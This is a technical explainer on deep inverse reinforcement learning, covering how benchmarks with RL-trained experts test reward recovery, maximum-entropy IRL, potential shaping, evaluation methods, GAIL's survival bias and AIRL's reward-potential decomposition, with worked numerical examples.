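# Recovering known rewards from RL-trained experts in deep inverse reinforcement learning

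## How a benchmark with a hidden reward works

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour. Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 1998, and researchers have since used IRL to teach a model helicopter manoeuvres from an expert pilot's flights and to predict the routes of taxis. Such applications are poor tests of the method because nobody can write down the pilot's reward to check whether the algorithm found it. Benchmarks in deep IRL, where a neural network represents the reward, avoid this problem by using an expert that researchers train themselves. They choose a reward, train a policy on it, and give the IRL algorithm only the policy's behaviour. They can then compare the reward the algorithm infers with the one they chose. In these experiments, copying the expert has been much easier than recovering its reward.

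### States, actions and rewards

A *state* describes the situation at one moment. For the "ant", a simulated four-legged robot used in many benchmarks, the state lists the positions and speeds of the body and joints. An *action* is what the agent does next, which for the ant means applying forces at its joints. The *dynamics* determine the next state from the current state and action, sometimes partly at random. The *reward* is a number for each step, such as the ant's forward speed. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy from a starting state produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions, and one complete run is an *episode*.

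The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Most of the theory discounts it, multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now counts for 0.81.

Reinforcement learning (RL) starts from a reward and searches by trial and error for a policy with a high expected return. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the reverse process, which infers a reward from behaviour. Following Russell, it also gives the usual reason for recovering the reward instead of copying the behaviour, which is that a small change in the environment can make a policy useless, while the goal behind it stays the same and can be used to train a new policy.

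### The protocol

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, followed a procedure that is typical of the field:

1. Researchers take an environment with a known reward, the *ground-truth reward*, and train a policy on it by RL. This policy is the *expert*. It is a program, and no human demonstrates anything.
2. They run the expert and record its trajectories without the rewards. Fu and colleagues supplied 50 demonstrations in their imitation benchmarks.
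3. They run the IRL algorithm on the recordings. Most deep methods also have the use of the simulator, where they can try actions and observe the next state, but the simulator returns no reward.
4. The algorithm outputs a learned reward, usually together with a policy that it trained along the way.
5. The researchers bring back the ground-truth reward and use it for scoring.

A raw return is hard to interpret alone, so papers usually report the returns of the expert and a random policy beside it. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a suite of small diagnostic tasks, rescales returns so that a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1. An alternative is to count how often the learner picks the same action as the expert, but Arora and Doshi object that a single wrong action in a critical state can ruin the task while barely changing the count.

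RL-trained experts are popular partly because, once trained, they can produce another thousand trajectories using only computer time, whereas a human demonstrator tires and must be paid. Their main attraction is that the reward they were trained on is known, so researchers can compare the recovered reward with it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) note in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that such a comparison is rarely possible outside benchmarks.

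The protocol assumes that the expert is near-optimal for its training reward. If training stalls and a simulated ant learns to drag one leg, the IRL algorithm cannot independently detect that the limp is a training failure, and it may fit a reward that favors limping. Researchers can avoid this problem in small environments. Freire and colleagues computed their experts exactly in the discrete tasks and wrote them by hand in the others. Nobody can compute the optimal gait of a simulated ant, so the expert there is whatever policy training produced.

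Human demonstrators fit the assumptions of IRL algorithms less well than RL-trained experts do. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that people are rarely perfectly optimal, and that their errors rarely follow the pattern these algorithms assume. A benchmark with an RL-trained expert is therefore probably a fairly easy case, so failure on it counts against a method, but success doesn't show how well the method would work with human demonstrators.

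### Maximum-entropy IRL

To infer a reward from behaviour, an algorithm needs a model of how rewards produce behaviour. Most deep methods build on maximum-entropy IRL, a model that Brian Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2008. In this model, the expert is more likely to take better actions but can still take worse ones. If the model instead assumed that the expert always takes the best action, one mistake in the recordings could rule out every sensible reward.

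Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the version now in common use. The expert maximises its return plus a bonus for entropy, meaning the randomness of its action choices. The policy that does this follows from two quantities, a soft Q-value for each state and action and a soft value V for each state:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s')]

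V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Here s' is the next state and E is the average over the dynamics. At the last step of an episode Q is the reward, and the calculation runs backwards from there. The third line means that the expert chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q). If two actions have soft Q-values of 1 and 0, the expert takes the worse one about 27% of the time. If the values are 10 and 0, it does so about once in 22,000 tries.

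The word "causal" in the primer's title refers to a correction of the 2008 model. In that model, which Snoswell, Singh and Ye re-derive in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the probability of its chance events times the exponential of its return. This works when the dynamics are deterministic, but when they involve chance, it gives too much weight to lucky runs. Freire and colleagues built a task to test for this problem. A safe path reaches the goal in two steps, while a shortcut reaches it in one step half the time and otherwise incurs a penalty of 100. An algorithm that uses the older formula may treat the shortcut's lucky outcome as something the agent can choose, and infer that the reward favours the gamble. The causal version lets each action depend only on what has happened so far.

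Fitting the reward is then a matter of maximum likelihood: adjust the parameters θ of the reward r_θ until the recorded trajectories are as probable as possible. Gleave and Toyer show that the gradient is a difference of two averages:

gradient = E_expert[Σ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ, aₜ)] − E_policy[Σ γᵗ ∇r_θ(sₜ, aₜ)]

The second term uses the soft-optimal policy for the current reward. Each update raises the reward in states that the expert visits more often than this policy does, and lowers it in states that the expert visits less often. When the two behave alike, the terms cancel and learning stops.

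In a small environment, a program can recompute the soft-optimal policy after each reward update. For a simulated ant, that would take a full RL run each time, so adversarial methods keep one policy, the *generator policy*, and improve it a little between reward updates. They also train a *discriminator*, a network that learns to tell the expert's transitions from the generator policy's, and derive the learned reward from it.

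The stopping rule suggests why copying the expert is easier than recovering its reward. Suppose the true reward is a weighted sum of features, such as speed and energy use. Gleave and Toyer recall an older result that if a policy's expected feature totals match the expert's, its return under the true reward must match too, whatever the true weights are. So the learner can match the expert's return with the wrong weights, and in general many sets of weights will do. The original justification by feature matching no longer holds when a neural network replaces the weighted sum, although Gleave and Toyer say the method still appears to work well in practice.

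### Why behaviour does not settle the reward

The simplest alternative to the true reward is a reward of zero everywhere. It makes every policy optimal, so it "explains" any expert, as Arora and Doshi remark. The maximum-entropy model mostly rules this out, because an agent with zero reward would pursue only the bonus for randomness, and a purposeful expert does not behave that way. Other rewards can still explain the same behavior. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026), which extends the framework to games with very large numbers of players, warns at the outset that trajectories generally do not determine a unique reward.

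One ambiguity is the reward's scale. Doubling every reward doubles every return without changing how policies rank, so an optimal expert would act the same way. A maximum-entropy expert would act less randomly, because its soft Q-values would be larger. Skalse and colleagues prove that this expert's behaviour determines the scale if its *temperature*, the weight on the entropy bonus, is known. In practice the algorithm assumes a temperature, and doubling both the reward and the temperature gives exactly the same behaviour.

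Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged if all episodes have the same length or run forever, but it can change the best policy if the agent can end an episode early. Freire and colleagues used a three-state task in two versions, one with a reward of +1 at every step and the other with −1. These rewards differ only by a constant, but the best policy is to stay to the end in the first version and to leave at once in the second.

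*Potential shaping* is a larger family of changes. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described it in 1999. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and replace the reward r(s, a, s') with

r(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

The optimal policies stay the same under any dynamics. If episodes can end, Φ must be zero in the terminal states, so adding a constant can change the optimal policies.

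A path with three states, S to M to G, shows the mechanism. The true reward is 0 for the first step and 1 for the second, and γ = 0.9, so the discounted total is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Now set Φ(M) = 5 and Φ(S) = Φ(G) = 0. The shaped rewards are:

- S to M: 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5
- M to G: 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4

The discounted total is 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9, as before. The potential added when the agent enters M is subtracted when it leaves. Over a trajectory of T steps, all the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The agent's actions cannot change the starting state s₀. The term γᵀΦ(s_T) is zero when the episode ends in a terminal state, and it shrinks towards zero when the episode goes on forever.

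Going straight to G is still best under the shaped reward, even if the agent can wait at M. Someone looking only at the shaped numbers would probably take M for the goal and G for a place to avoid, and might expect a policy trained on them to stop at M. Each wait has a shaped reward of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5, which is higher than the −4 for leaving. But waiting once and then leaving totals −0.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = −4.1, and waiting forever totals −5. Both are worse than leaving immediately, by the same margins as under the true reward.

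More data from the same environment does not help distinguish the true reward from shaped versions of it. Shaping lowers the soft Q-value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so neither the action probabilities nor the likelihood of any recording changes. Snoswell and colleagues write that maximum entropy leads to a unique solution for the reward parameters, but they use linear rewards on a fixed set of features, which can be too narrow to express the shaped alternatives. A network that takes in the state, the action and the next state can express all of them. Fu and colleagues conclude that IRL cannot in general identify the true reward within this family unless one restricts the rewards it may learn.

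How much of the reward can be recovered also depends on which states and actions the demonstrations cover. Given unlimited data, a maximum-entropy expert eventually tries every action in every state it can reach. An optimal expert may keep to a narrow route, and Skalse and colleagues show that its trajectories then barely constrain the reward elsewhere, except that leaving the route must not give a higher return. Fifty trajectories from a well-trained expert are probably closer to the second case.

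### Four tests of a learned reward

Many rewards fit the same behaviour, so a benchmark's result depends on what the researchers measure. Four tests recur in the literature, listed here from the weakest evidence about the reward to the strongest.

**Return of the generator policy.** Researchers measure the return of the policy that the IRL run produced under the ground-truth reward. The test takes little compute, but Fu and colleagues concede that in a sense it is "testing on the training set". The policy can score well even when the final reward is useless, because it may have learned from a reward that kept changing during training, and a new policy trained on the final reward may not learn the same behaviour. A policy may also get a good return without imitating the expert. On the +1 and −1 tasks, Freire and colleagues ran three implementations of generative adversarial imitation learning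 (GAIL), which trains a policy until a discriminator cannot tell it from the expert. Two of them matched the expert on the +1 version but did worse than random on the −1 version, because they had a built-in bias towards long episodes. The third had the opposite bias and the opposite results. Any of the three could therefore have appeared successful if tested only on the version that suited its bias.

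In a retraining test, researchers freeze the learned reward, train a new policy on it from scratch in the same environment, and measure that policy's return under the ground-truth reward. The learned reward then has to guide an untrained policy, which visits states the expert never saw. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) found that the original policy could do well while newly trained ones did badly, though it studied rewards learned from comparisons between pairs of trajectories, not from demonstrations as in IRL. Training length also matters. In a glucose-monitoring task in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a retrained policy got worse when it trained for substantially more steps than the reward-learning phase had used.

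Retraining can miss errors in a learned reward that the original environment doesn't expose. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. A new policy trained on this reward goes to A and passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, a policy trained on the same reward goes to C, the user's least preferred state. A good reward can also fail the test if the RL algorithm is too weak to optimise it.

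**Transfer.** Researchers retrain on the learned reward after changing the dynamics: they move a wall, or disable two of the ant's legs. This catches some rewards that only describe the old route. In the three-state example, suppose the algorithm stored its shaped reward by state and action, so that "go right at S" is worth 4.5. Put a wall between S and M, and the entry is still 4.5. A new policy can now collect 4.5 at every step by pushing against the wall. (Rewards that survive every such change are called disentangled.)

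A transfer test can miss faults that its change to the environment does not expose. Lengthening the road to A, for example, would not expose the reward that ranks C above B. Theory offers little reassurance about untested changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward that may depend on the next state can fit the old environment perfectly and still have any expected value for actions whose dynamics have changed. A low score is also ambiguous, because the altered environment may simply be harder. Fu and colleagues therefore trained a policy on the ground-truth reward in the altered environment to find out what return was attainable.

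Researchers can compare the learned reward directly with the ground-truth reward, without training a policy. Simply subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because equivalent rewards can have very different values, such as 4.5 and −4 in one and 0 and 1 in the other. Gleave and colleagues devised the EPIC distance for this purpose. It removes the effects of potential shaping and scale, then gives a distance from 0 to 1. They prove that if the comparison covers the transitions that matter, a small distance limits how much return can be lost by optimising the learned reward, even under different dynamics.

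Comparing a learned reward directly with the true one can miss errors on transitions outside the sample used. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), a network trained to reproduce the true reward on an expert's transitions matched it closely there but gave significantly different values in a modified environment, which a comparison on the expert's data alone would not have revealed. A large distance from the true reward is also weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because a reward can be wrong in many places and still lead to a good policy. In the same paper, one learned reward gave distorted outputs in a new environment but still produced good behaviour there.

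## GAIL: matching the expert without recovering its reward

Early IRL algorithms were slow because they had to rerun RL after each change to the reward. Researchers also often judged the learned reward only by the policy it produced. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why anyone should learn a reward in that case. Their algorithm, GAIL, trains the policy directly, but it also computes a reward-like signal during training that is easy to mistake for the expert's reward.

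### From rewards to visits

GAIL works with the *occupancy measure* of a policy, which is a discounted count of how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there:

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

A policy's expected return is the sum of ρ_π(s, a) · r(s, a) over all state-action pairs, so a policy that matches the expert's occupancy measure also matches its expected return under any state-action reward. Matching the expert's feature totals guarantees this only when the reward is a weighted sum of those features.

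Ho and Ermon prove that if maximum-entropy IRL can choose any reward, with no preference among them, then a policy trained on the reward it finds has exactly the expert's occupancy measure, meaning that it visits each state-action pair as often as the expert does. In the proof, the reward consists of the Lagrange multipliers that enforce this match, one for each state-action pair. An algorithm that matches the expert's visits some other way doesn't need to find the reward.

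Exact matching is no use in practice. A few recordings cover a tiny part of a robot's possible states, and a policy that matched them exactly could never go anywhere else. GAIL instead uses a discriminator to measure the mismatch. Let D(s, a) be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the expert (Ho and Ermon's own D is one minus this). The objective is

min over π, max over D:  E_expert[log D(s, a)] + E_policy[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

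where H is the policy's entropy and λ its weight. With the best possible D, the first two terms equal, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures. This is a measure of difference that is zero only when they are identical.

The algorithm alternates between the two networks:

1. Run the current generator policy and record the state-action pairs it visits.
2. Take one gradient step on the discriminator, raising D on the expert's pairs and lowering it on the policy's.
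3. Give each pair the policy visited the reward −log(1 − D(s, a)), and take one RL step on those rewards. Ho and Ermon used TRPO, an RL algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in a single step.

A state-action pair with D = 0.1 gets a reward of 0.11, one with D = 0.5 gets 0.69, and one with D = 0.9 gets 2.30. The reward for a given pair changes during training. An action that the policy takes far less often than the expert does may get 2.30 now and 0.69 a hundred iterations later, when the policy takes it as often as the expert.

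### The original experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control tasks: three small classic problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and six simulated robot tasks. They trained the experts with TRPO on each task's standard reward, then sampled between 1 and 25 trajectories from each expert, or 80 to 240 for the humanoid. Each trajectory held only about 50 state-action pairs. The main baseline was behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action from the state, without interacting with the simulator. A small error can take the cloned policy to a state missing from the expert's trajectories, where its next error is likely to be larger.

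| Task | Trajectories | Random policy | Expert | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1 | 19 | 200 | 72 | 200 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −282 | 4,463 | −494 | 4,516 |
| Hopper | 4 | 14 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,614 |
| Hopper | 25 | 14 | 3,571 | 3,384 | 3,561 |
| Walker | 4 | 1 | 6,717 | 32 | 4,878 |
| Ant | 4 | −70 | 4,228 | 1,612 | 3,187 |
| Ant | 25 | −70 | 4,228 | 3,236 | 4,133 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 123 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 10,201 |
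| Reacher | 4 | −43 | −4 | −11 | −67 |

With four trajectories, about 200 state-action pairs, GAIL matched the expert on Hopper (a one-legged robot), while cloning barely beat a random policy. The exception was Reacher, a simple arm that moves to a target, where GAIL with four trajectories did worse than random. A small entropy bonus raised its score from −67 to −32, still well below cloning's. Ho and Ermon left the bonus out (λ = 0) on every other task.

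GAIL needed few demonstrations but a lot of simulation, with 25 million steps for most of the robots and 75 million for the humanoid. The comparison with cloning also depends on how heavily the demonstrations were subsampled. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) reproduced the set-up by keeping only every 20th step of each trajectory, and they report that cloning is competitive with GAIL when it gets the full trajectories. Some individual figures are also unreliable. For the larger robots, the averages seem to come from a single trained policy per setting, which would explain why cloning on Walker scored 5,947 with 11 trajectories and only 1,263 with 18.

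All of these numbers are returns of the generator policy, the weakest of the four tests. They are good evidence that GAIL imitates well. Ho and Ermon did not train a new policy on the discriminator, and had no reason to, since they designed GAIL to avoid recovering a reward.

### Why the final discriminator is not a reward

For a fixed policy, the best discriminator maximises ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D) at each state-action pair, where ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure. Setting the derivative to zero gives

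D(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / (ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a))

When the policy matches the expert, their occupancy measures are equal and the discriminator D is 1/2 at every state-action pair they visit. The reward −log(1 − D) is then 0.69 everywhere. In episodes of fixed length, a new policy trained on it would receive as much reward for lying on the floor as for running. Fu and colleagues call GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward for this reason.

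This is the all-zero reward from the previous section, shifted by a constant. The entropy bonus protects maximum-entropy IRL against it, but GAIL with λ = 0 has no entropy bonus. With a positive λ, the policy stops slightly short of matching the expert, and the discriminator's output keeps a slight slope that offsets the bonus's push towards randomness. In theory, the learner's behaviour is optimal for the reward given by that slope plus the entropy bonus, but only under the dynamics it trained in.

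The argument that the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere assumes that the learner matches the expert perfectly and the discriminator is optimal, so a discriminator from earlier in the run may still carry information about the reward. For example, if a maximum-entropy expert in a one-step task takes actions A, B and C 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, the true reward ranks them in that order. The table gives the optimal discriminator for this task against three different learners.

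| Learner's action frequencies | D(A) | D(B) | D(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained: 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Partly trained: 70%, 5%, 25% | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Matched: 80%, 15%, 5% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The discriminator ranks the actions correctly against the untrained learner. It ranks B first against the partly trained one, because B is the action that learner most underuses relative to the expert. This ranking helps correct that learner, but a new policy trained on the frozen values would always choose B. Even the first row is less reliable in longer tasks, because visit counts also depend on the dynamics. A state can be common in the recordings only because it lies on the way to another state.

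Real discriminators keep some slope during training. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) plotted the discriminator's outputs on the pairs that GAIL's policy visited in a small version of Space Invaders. Many of the outputs correspond to D between 0.27 and 0.5, with a tail down to about 0.12. But slope alone is not evidence of a good reward. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) suspect that a discriminator can overfit the demonstrations and give the expert's own transitions incorrectly high rewards. Testing whether a discriminator stopped early is useful requires retraining a policy on it. Fu and colleagues report that GAIL fails to generalise when the dynamics change.

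### Survival and termination bias

Episode endings create a second problem with using GAIL's scores as evidence about its reward. In Hopper, an episode ends when the robot falls. Kostrikov and colleagues noticed that common implementations implicitly assign zero reward to everything after the end. The reward formula −log(1 − D) is positive for every D between 0 and 1, so continuing the episode always earns more than ending it, whatever the discriminator has learned (*survival bias*). Another common formula, log D, is always negative, so the agent can avoid further negative reward by ending the episode (*termination bias*).

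Suppose Hopper's ground-truth reward at each step is 1 for staying upright plus the forward speed, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. The numbers below are invented but close to the real scale.

| Behaviour | Steps | Return at constant +1 | Return at constant −1 | Ground-truth return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topples forward at speed 1 | 20 | 20 | −20 | 40 |
| Stands still | 1,000 | 1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
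| Hops at speed 2.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | −1,000 | 3,500 |

A policy trained on a constant reward of +1 learns to balance. It looks competent on video and earns 29% of the hopping expert's return, although the reward contains no information about hopping or the expert. With a constant reward of −1, the best policy is to fall over as soon as possible.

Kostrikov and colleagues ran almost this experiment. They froze an untrained discriminator at D = 0.5, so that every step earned a reward of 0.69, and trained a policy on Hopper without demonstrations. The policy reached a return of around 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's, and beat behavioural cloning.

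The same positive formula does harm in tasks where the agent should finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two states and a goal. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal, while the learner returns to the first state once before finishing. With natural logarithms and a discount of 0.99, the best discriminator gives a reward of 0.69 for the first move, 1.10 for the move to the goal and 0 for going back. The expert's route earns 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78, but the detour earns 2.44 because it collects the 0.69 twice. The learner therefore gets more reward for looping, even though the discriminator correctly classifies the backward step as unlike the expert's behavior. Ho and Ermon's theory does not cover this case because it assumes infinite trajectories.

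*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* addresses this by treating the end of the episode as a state like any other. The program adds an "episode over" state, marked by an extra input, to both the expert's and the learner's recordings, and the discriminator learns a reward for it. If the expert rarely falls and the learner often does, that state gets a low reward. Kostrikov and colleagues tested this with 600 human demonstrations on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block in as few steps as possible. GAIL's usual formula without the extra state failed completely, while their version learned quickly.

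*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) recommends a different remedy, a formula that can take either sign, and claims that such formulas are unbiased. I think that claim is too strong for at least one of them.

The reward log D − log(1 − D), which Fu and colleagues use in AIRL, is positive when D is above 1/2 and negative when it is below. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that an untrained policy is easy to tell from an expert, so almost all of its early rewards are negative, and the first thing agents learn is often to end the episode.

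In a study that trained more than 500,000 agents, Orsini and colleagues measured how much the bias matters. In five of their ten tasks, episodes last longer when the agent behaves better. On those tasks, −log(1 − D) did much better than the other formulas when the program gave no learned reward for the end of the episode. The advantage disappeared once they added the "episode over" state. They conclude that the bias, rather than imitation of the expert, had driven much of the learning.

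This weakens some of the 2016 results more than others. Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid all end early when the robot fails, so survival bias may have helped GAIL there. On Cartpole the standard reward is +1 for every step the pole stays up, so a constant positive reward is correct. HalfCheetah episodes never end early, and GAIL still matched the expert from four trajectories, which survival bias cannot explain. *IMITATION* (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022) also found GAIL close to the expert on Hopper with early termination switched off. So GAIL does imitate the expert, but a good return on a task with variable-length episodes is poor evidence that its discriminator learned much.

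### Choosing the formula by search

For years researchers derived the formula that turns D into a reward from some measure of divergence between distributions. Chirra and colleagues searched for one instead. They started from four known formulas and had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, combine pairs of them into new ones, written as code. For each of 200 candidates they trained a policy on the small Space Invaders game and kept the candidates whose policies behaved most like the expert. The winner, with x = log D − log(1 − D), was

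r(x) = 0.5 · sigmoid(x) · (tanh(x) + 1)

| Formula | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL: −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| AIRL: x | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |
| FAIRL: −x · exp(x) | 0.24 | 0 | −19.8 |
| Found by search | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.89 |

The new formula's reward stays between 0 and 1 and is close to 0 for behaviour clearly unlike the expert's. Chirra and colleagues think this makes the training signal less noisy. In the game used for the search, the new formula raised the normalised return by 12.5% over GAIL. It also beat all four older formulas on two other small games. On simulated robots it had the best mean, though AIRL's median was slightly higher. The gain depends on how the discriminator is regularised. The new formula beat GAIL with three regularisation methods and lost with two.

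Because the formula is always positive, it has a survival bias of its own. This bias cannot have helped on the robots, where every episode lasted 1,000 steps, but it may explain some of the gain on the games, where episode length varied.

The search used the Wasserstein distance between the learner's and the expert's trajectories as its criterion, rather than return. This distance is roughly the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other, and it has the practical advantage of not requiring the ground-truth reward. Chirra and colleagues then reported the results as normalised return. Both measures describe the policy, and Chirra and colleagues state that their aim is imitation, not recovering a reward. A formula of this kind could not recover the reward from a perfectly matched run anyway, because it depends only on D, which is then 1/2 for every action the expert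 takes. The new formula gives all of these actions 0.25, whether they are good or bad.

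## AIRL: separating the reward from the dynamics

GAIL's discriminator holds no information about the reward once the learner matches the expert. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu and colleagues proposed in 2017, changes the form of the discriminator so that a usable reward remains at that point, when the discriminator's output is 1/2. AIRL is also designed to remove from that reward anything that reflects the training environment rather than the expert's goal.

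### Putting the policy inside the discriminator

The change to the discriminator goes back to a theoretical paper. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, started from the best possible discriminator for whole trajectories, p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ)), where p(τ) is the probability of trajectory τ under the expert and q(τ) its probability under the generator policy. An ordinary discriminator has to learn this entire ratio. But a program can compute the action probabilities in q(τ) from the policy network, so Finn and colleagues insert q(τ) as a known number and leave only p(τ) to be learned. They write p(τ) in the maximum-entropy form, with R(τ) for the learned return and Z for a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one:

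D(τ) = (exp R(τ) / Z) / (exp R(τ) / Z + q(τ))

The best R is the one that makes exp R(τ) / Z equal to p(τ), and it no longer depends on the generator policy. Finn and colleagues prove that training this discriminator follows the same gradient as guided cost learning, an earlier algorithm that approximates maximum-entropy IRL from samples. They also point out that GAIL leaves the policy's probabilities out of its discriminator, so nobody can extract a reward from it after training.

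Their paper contains no experiments. Fu and colleagues implemented the method, which they call GAN-GCL, and it learned very poorly. They blame high variance and overfitting. Using whole trajectories as training examples gives only 50 positive examples from 50 demonstrations, and whole trajectories are also too easy to classify. Suppose the expert's actions fit the learned model slightly better than the policy's, by 0.1 in log-probability per step. Over 500 steps the difference adds up to 50, so D is within 10⁻²¹ of 1 and the discriminator has almost nothing left to learn from.

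AIRL applies the same idea to single steps:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

Here π(a | s) is the generator policy's probability for the action, and f is the network being trained. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), and with this discriminator the expression simplifies:

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

The average of −log π is the policy's entropy. A policy that maximises this reward over an episode therefore maximises its return under f plus the entropy bonus, as the expert in maximum-entropy IRL does under the true reward. The discriminator's own update also has a simple form:

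gradient = E_expert[(1 − D) ∇f] − E_policy[D ∇f]

The discriminator update raises f on the expert's steps and lowers it on the policy's steps, with more weight on steps the discriminator classifies badly. When D is close to 1/2 everywhere, the update's gradient is half the maximum-likelihood gradient for f, without the discounting. When D is far from 1/2, the factor D partly corrects for sampling from the current policy instead of the soft-optimal policy for the current f, which the maximum-likelihood gradient requires.

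Training has converged when the policy matches the expert and D is 1/2 on every step. That requires exp f = π, and since π now equals the expert's policy π_E,

f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s)

In the earlier one-step task, where the expert chooses A, B and C 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, f is −0.22 for A, −1.90 for B and −3.00 for C, which are the true rewards up to a constant. f takes these values even against an untrained learner, because the known π already accounts for how often the learner chooses each action. In longer tasks, however, until the learner matches the expert, the best f also contains the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's visit frequency for the state to the learner's.

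### Why log π is a poor reward

In the maximum-entropy model the expert's policy is exp(Q − V), so log π_E equals Q − V. Gleave and Toyer call this the *soft advantage*: the soft Q-value of an action minus the soft value of the state. Written out with the true reward r, it is

f(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s')] − V(s)

This is the true reward with potential shaping, where the potential is the expert's value function. It is a valid reward in the training environment. But f takes only the state and action as input, so if the dynamics change, its V(s') term still refers to the next state under the old dynamics.

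A new policy trained on log π_E with the same entropy bonus reproduces the expert under any dynamics. Suppose the soft value of every next state is zero. The soft value of the current state is then log Σₐ exp(log π_E(a | s)), which is log 1 = 0 because the expert's probabilities sum to one. A value of zero everywhere is therefore the consistent solution, so only the immediate reward affects the choice of action, and the agent picks each action with probability exp(log π_E) = π_E. The dynamics don't enter the calculation, so retraining on this reward only copies the policy, and does so slowly.

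A fork with two doors illustrates the problem. The left door leads to cell L, where the reward is 1, and the right door leads to cell R, where it is 0. The episode ends after one more step, and there is no discounting. The soft Q-values at the fork are 1 and 0, so V = log(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.313, and the soft-optimal expert goes left with probability 0.731. AIRL's state-action reward is 1 − 1.313 = −0.313 for going left and 0 − 1.313 = −1.313 for going right.

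If the doors are swapped so that left leads to R, a policy retrained on the state-action reward still goes left 73.1% of the time. It reaches L in only 26.9% of episodes and earns 0.269 on average. The swap doesn't change a reward attached to the cells, 1 for L and 0 for R. A policy trained on that reward goes right with probability 0.731 and earns 0.731 on average, the same as the expert earned before the swap.

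### Splitting f into a reward and a potential

An obvious remedy is to let f depend on the state alone. But log π_E differs between actions in the same state, so a discriminator with such an f could never reach 1/2, and the policy would get no guidance about which door to take. Fu and colleagues instead build f from two networks:

f(s, a, s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

The network g is the learned reward, and h is a learned potential. Actions now affect f through the state they lead to. The left door has a higher f because h(L) is higher than h(R). After training, the researchers discard h and retrain on g.

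At the fork, call the starting cell F and set h to zero at the end of the episode. For the discriminator to reach 1/2, f must equal the expert's log-probability on all four possible transitions:

- F to L: g(F) + h(L) − h(F) = −0.313
- F to R: g(F) + h(R) − h(F) = −1.313
- L to the end: g(L) − h(L) = 0
- R to the end: g(R) − h(R) = 0

The zeros appear because the expert has no choice to make in L or R. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives h(L) − h(R) = 1, and the last two then give g(L) − g(R) = 1, the true difference in reward between the cells. The recordings must include the steps out of L and R, because g(L) and g(R) would not appear in any equation if the recordings stopped on arrival.

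The full algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run the generator policy and record its transitions.
2. Train g and h together, as parts of the discriminator, to tell the expert's transitions from the policy's.
3. Give each of the policy's transitions the reward f(s, a, s') − log π(a | s).
4. Improve the policy on these rewards with an RL algorithm. Fu and colleagues used TRPO in the robot tasks and the maze.

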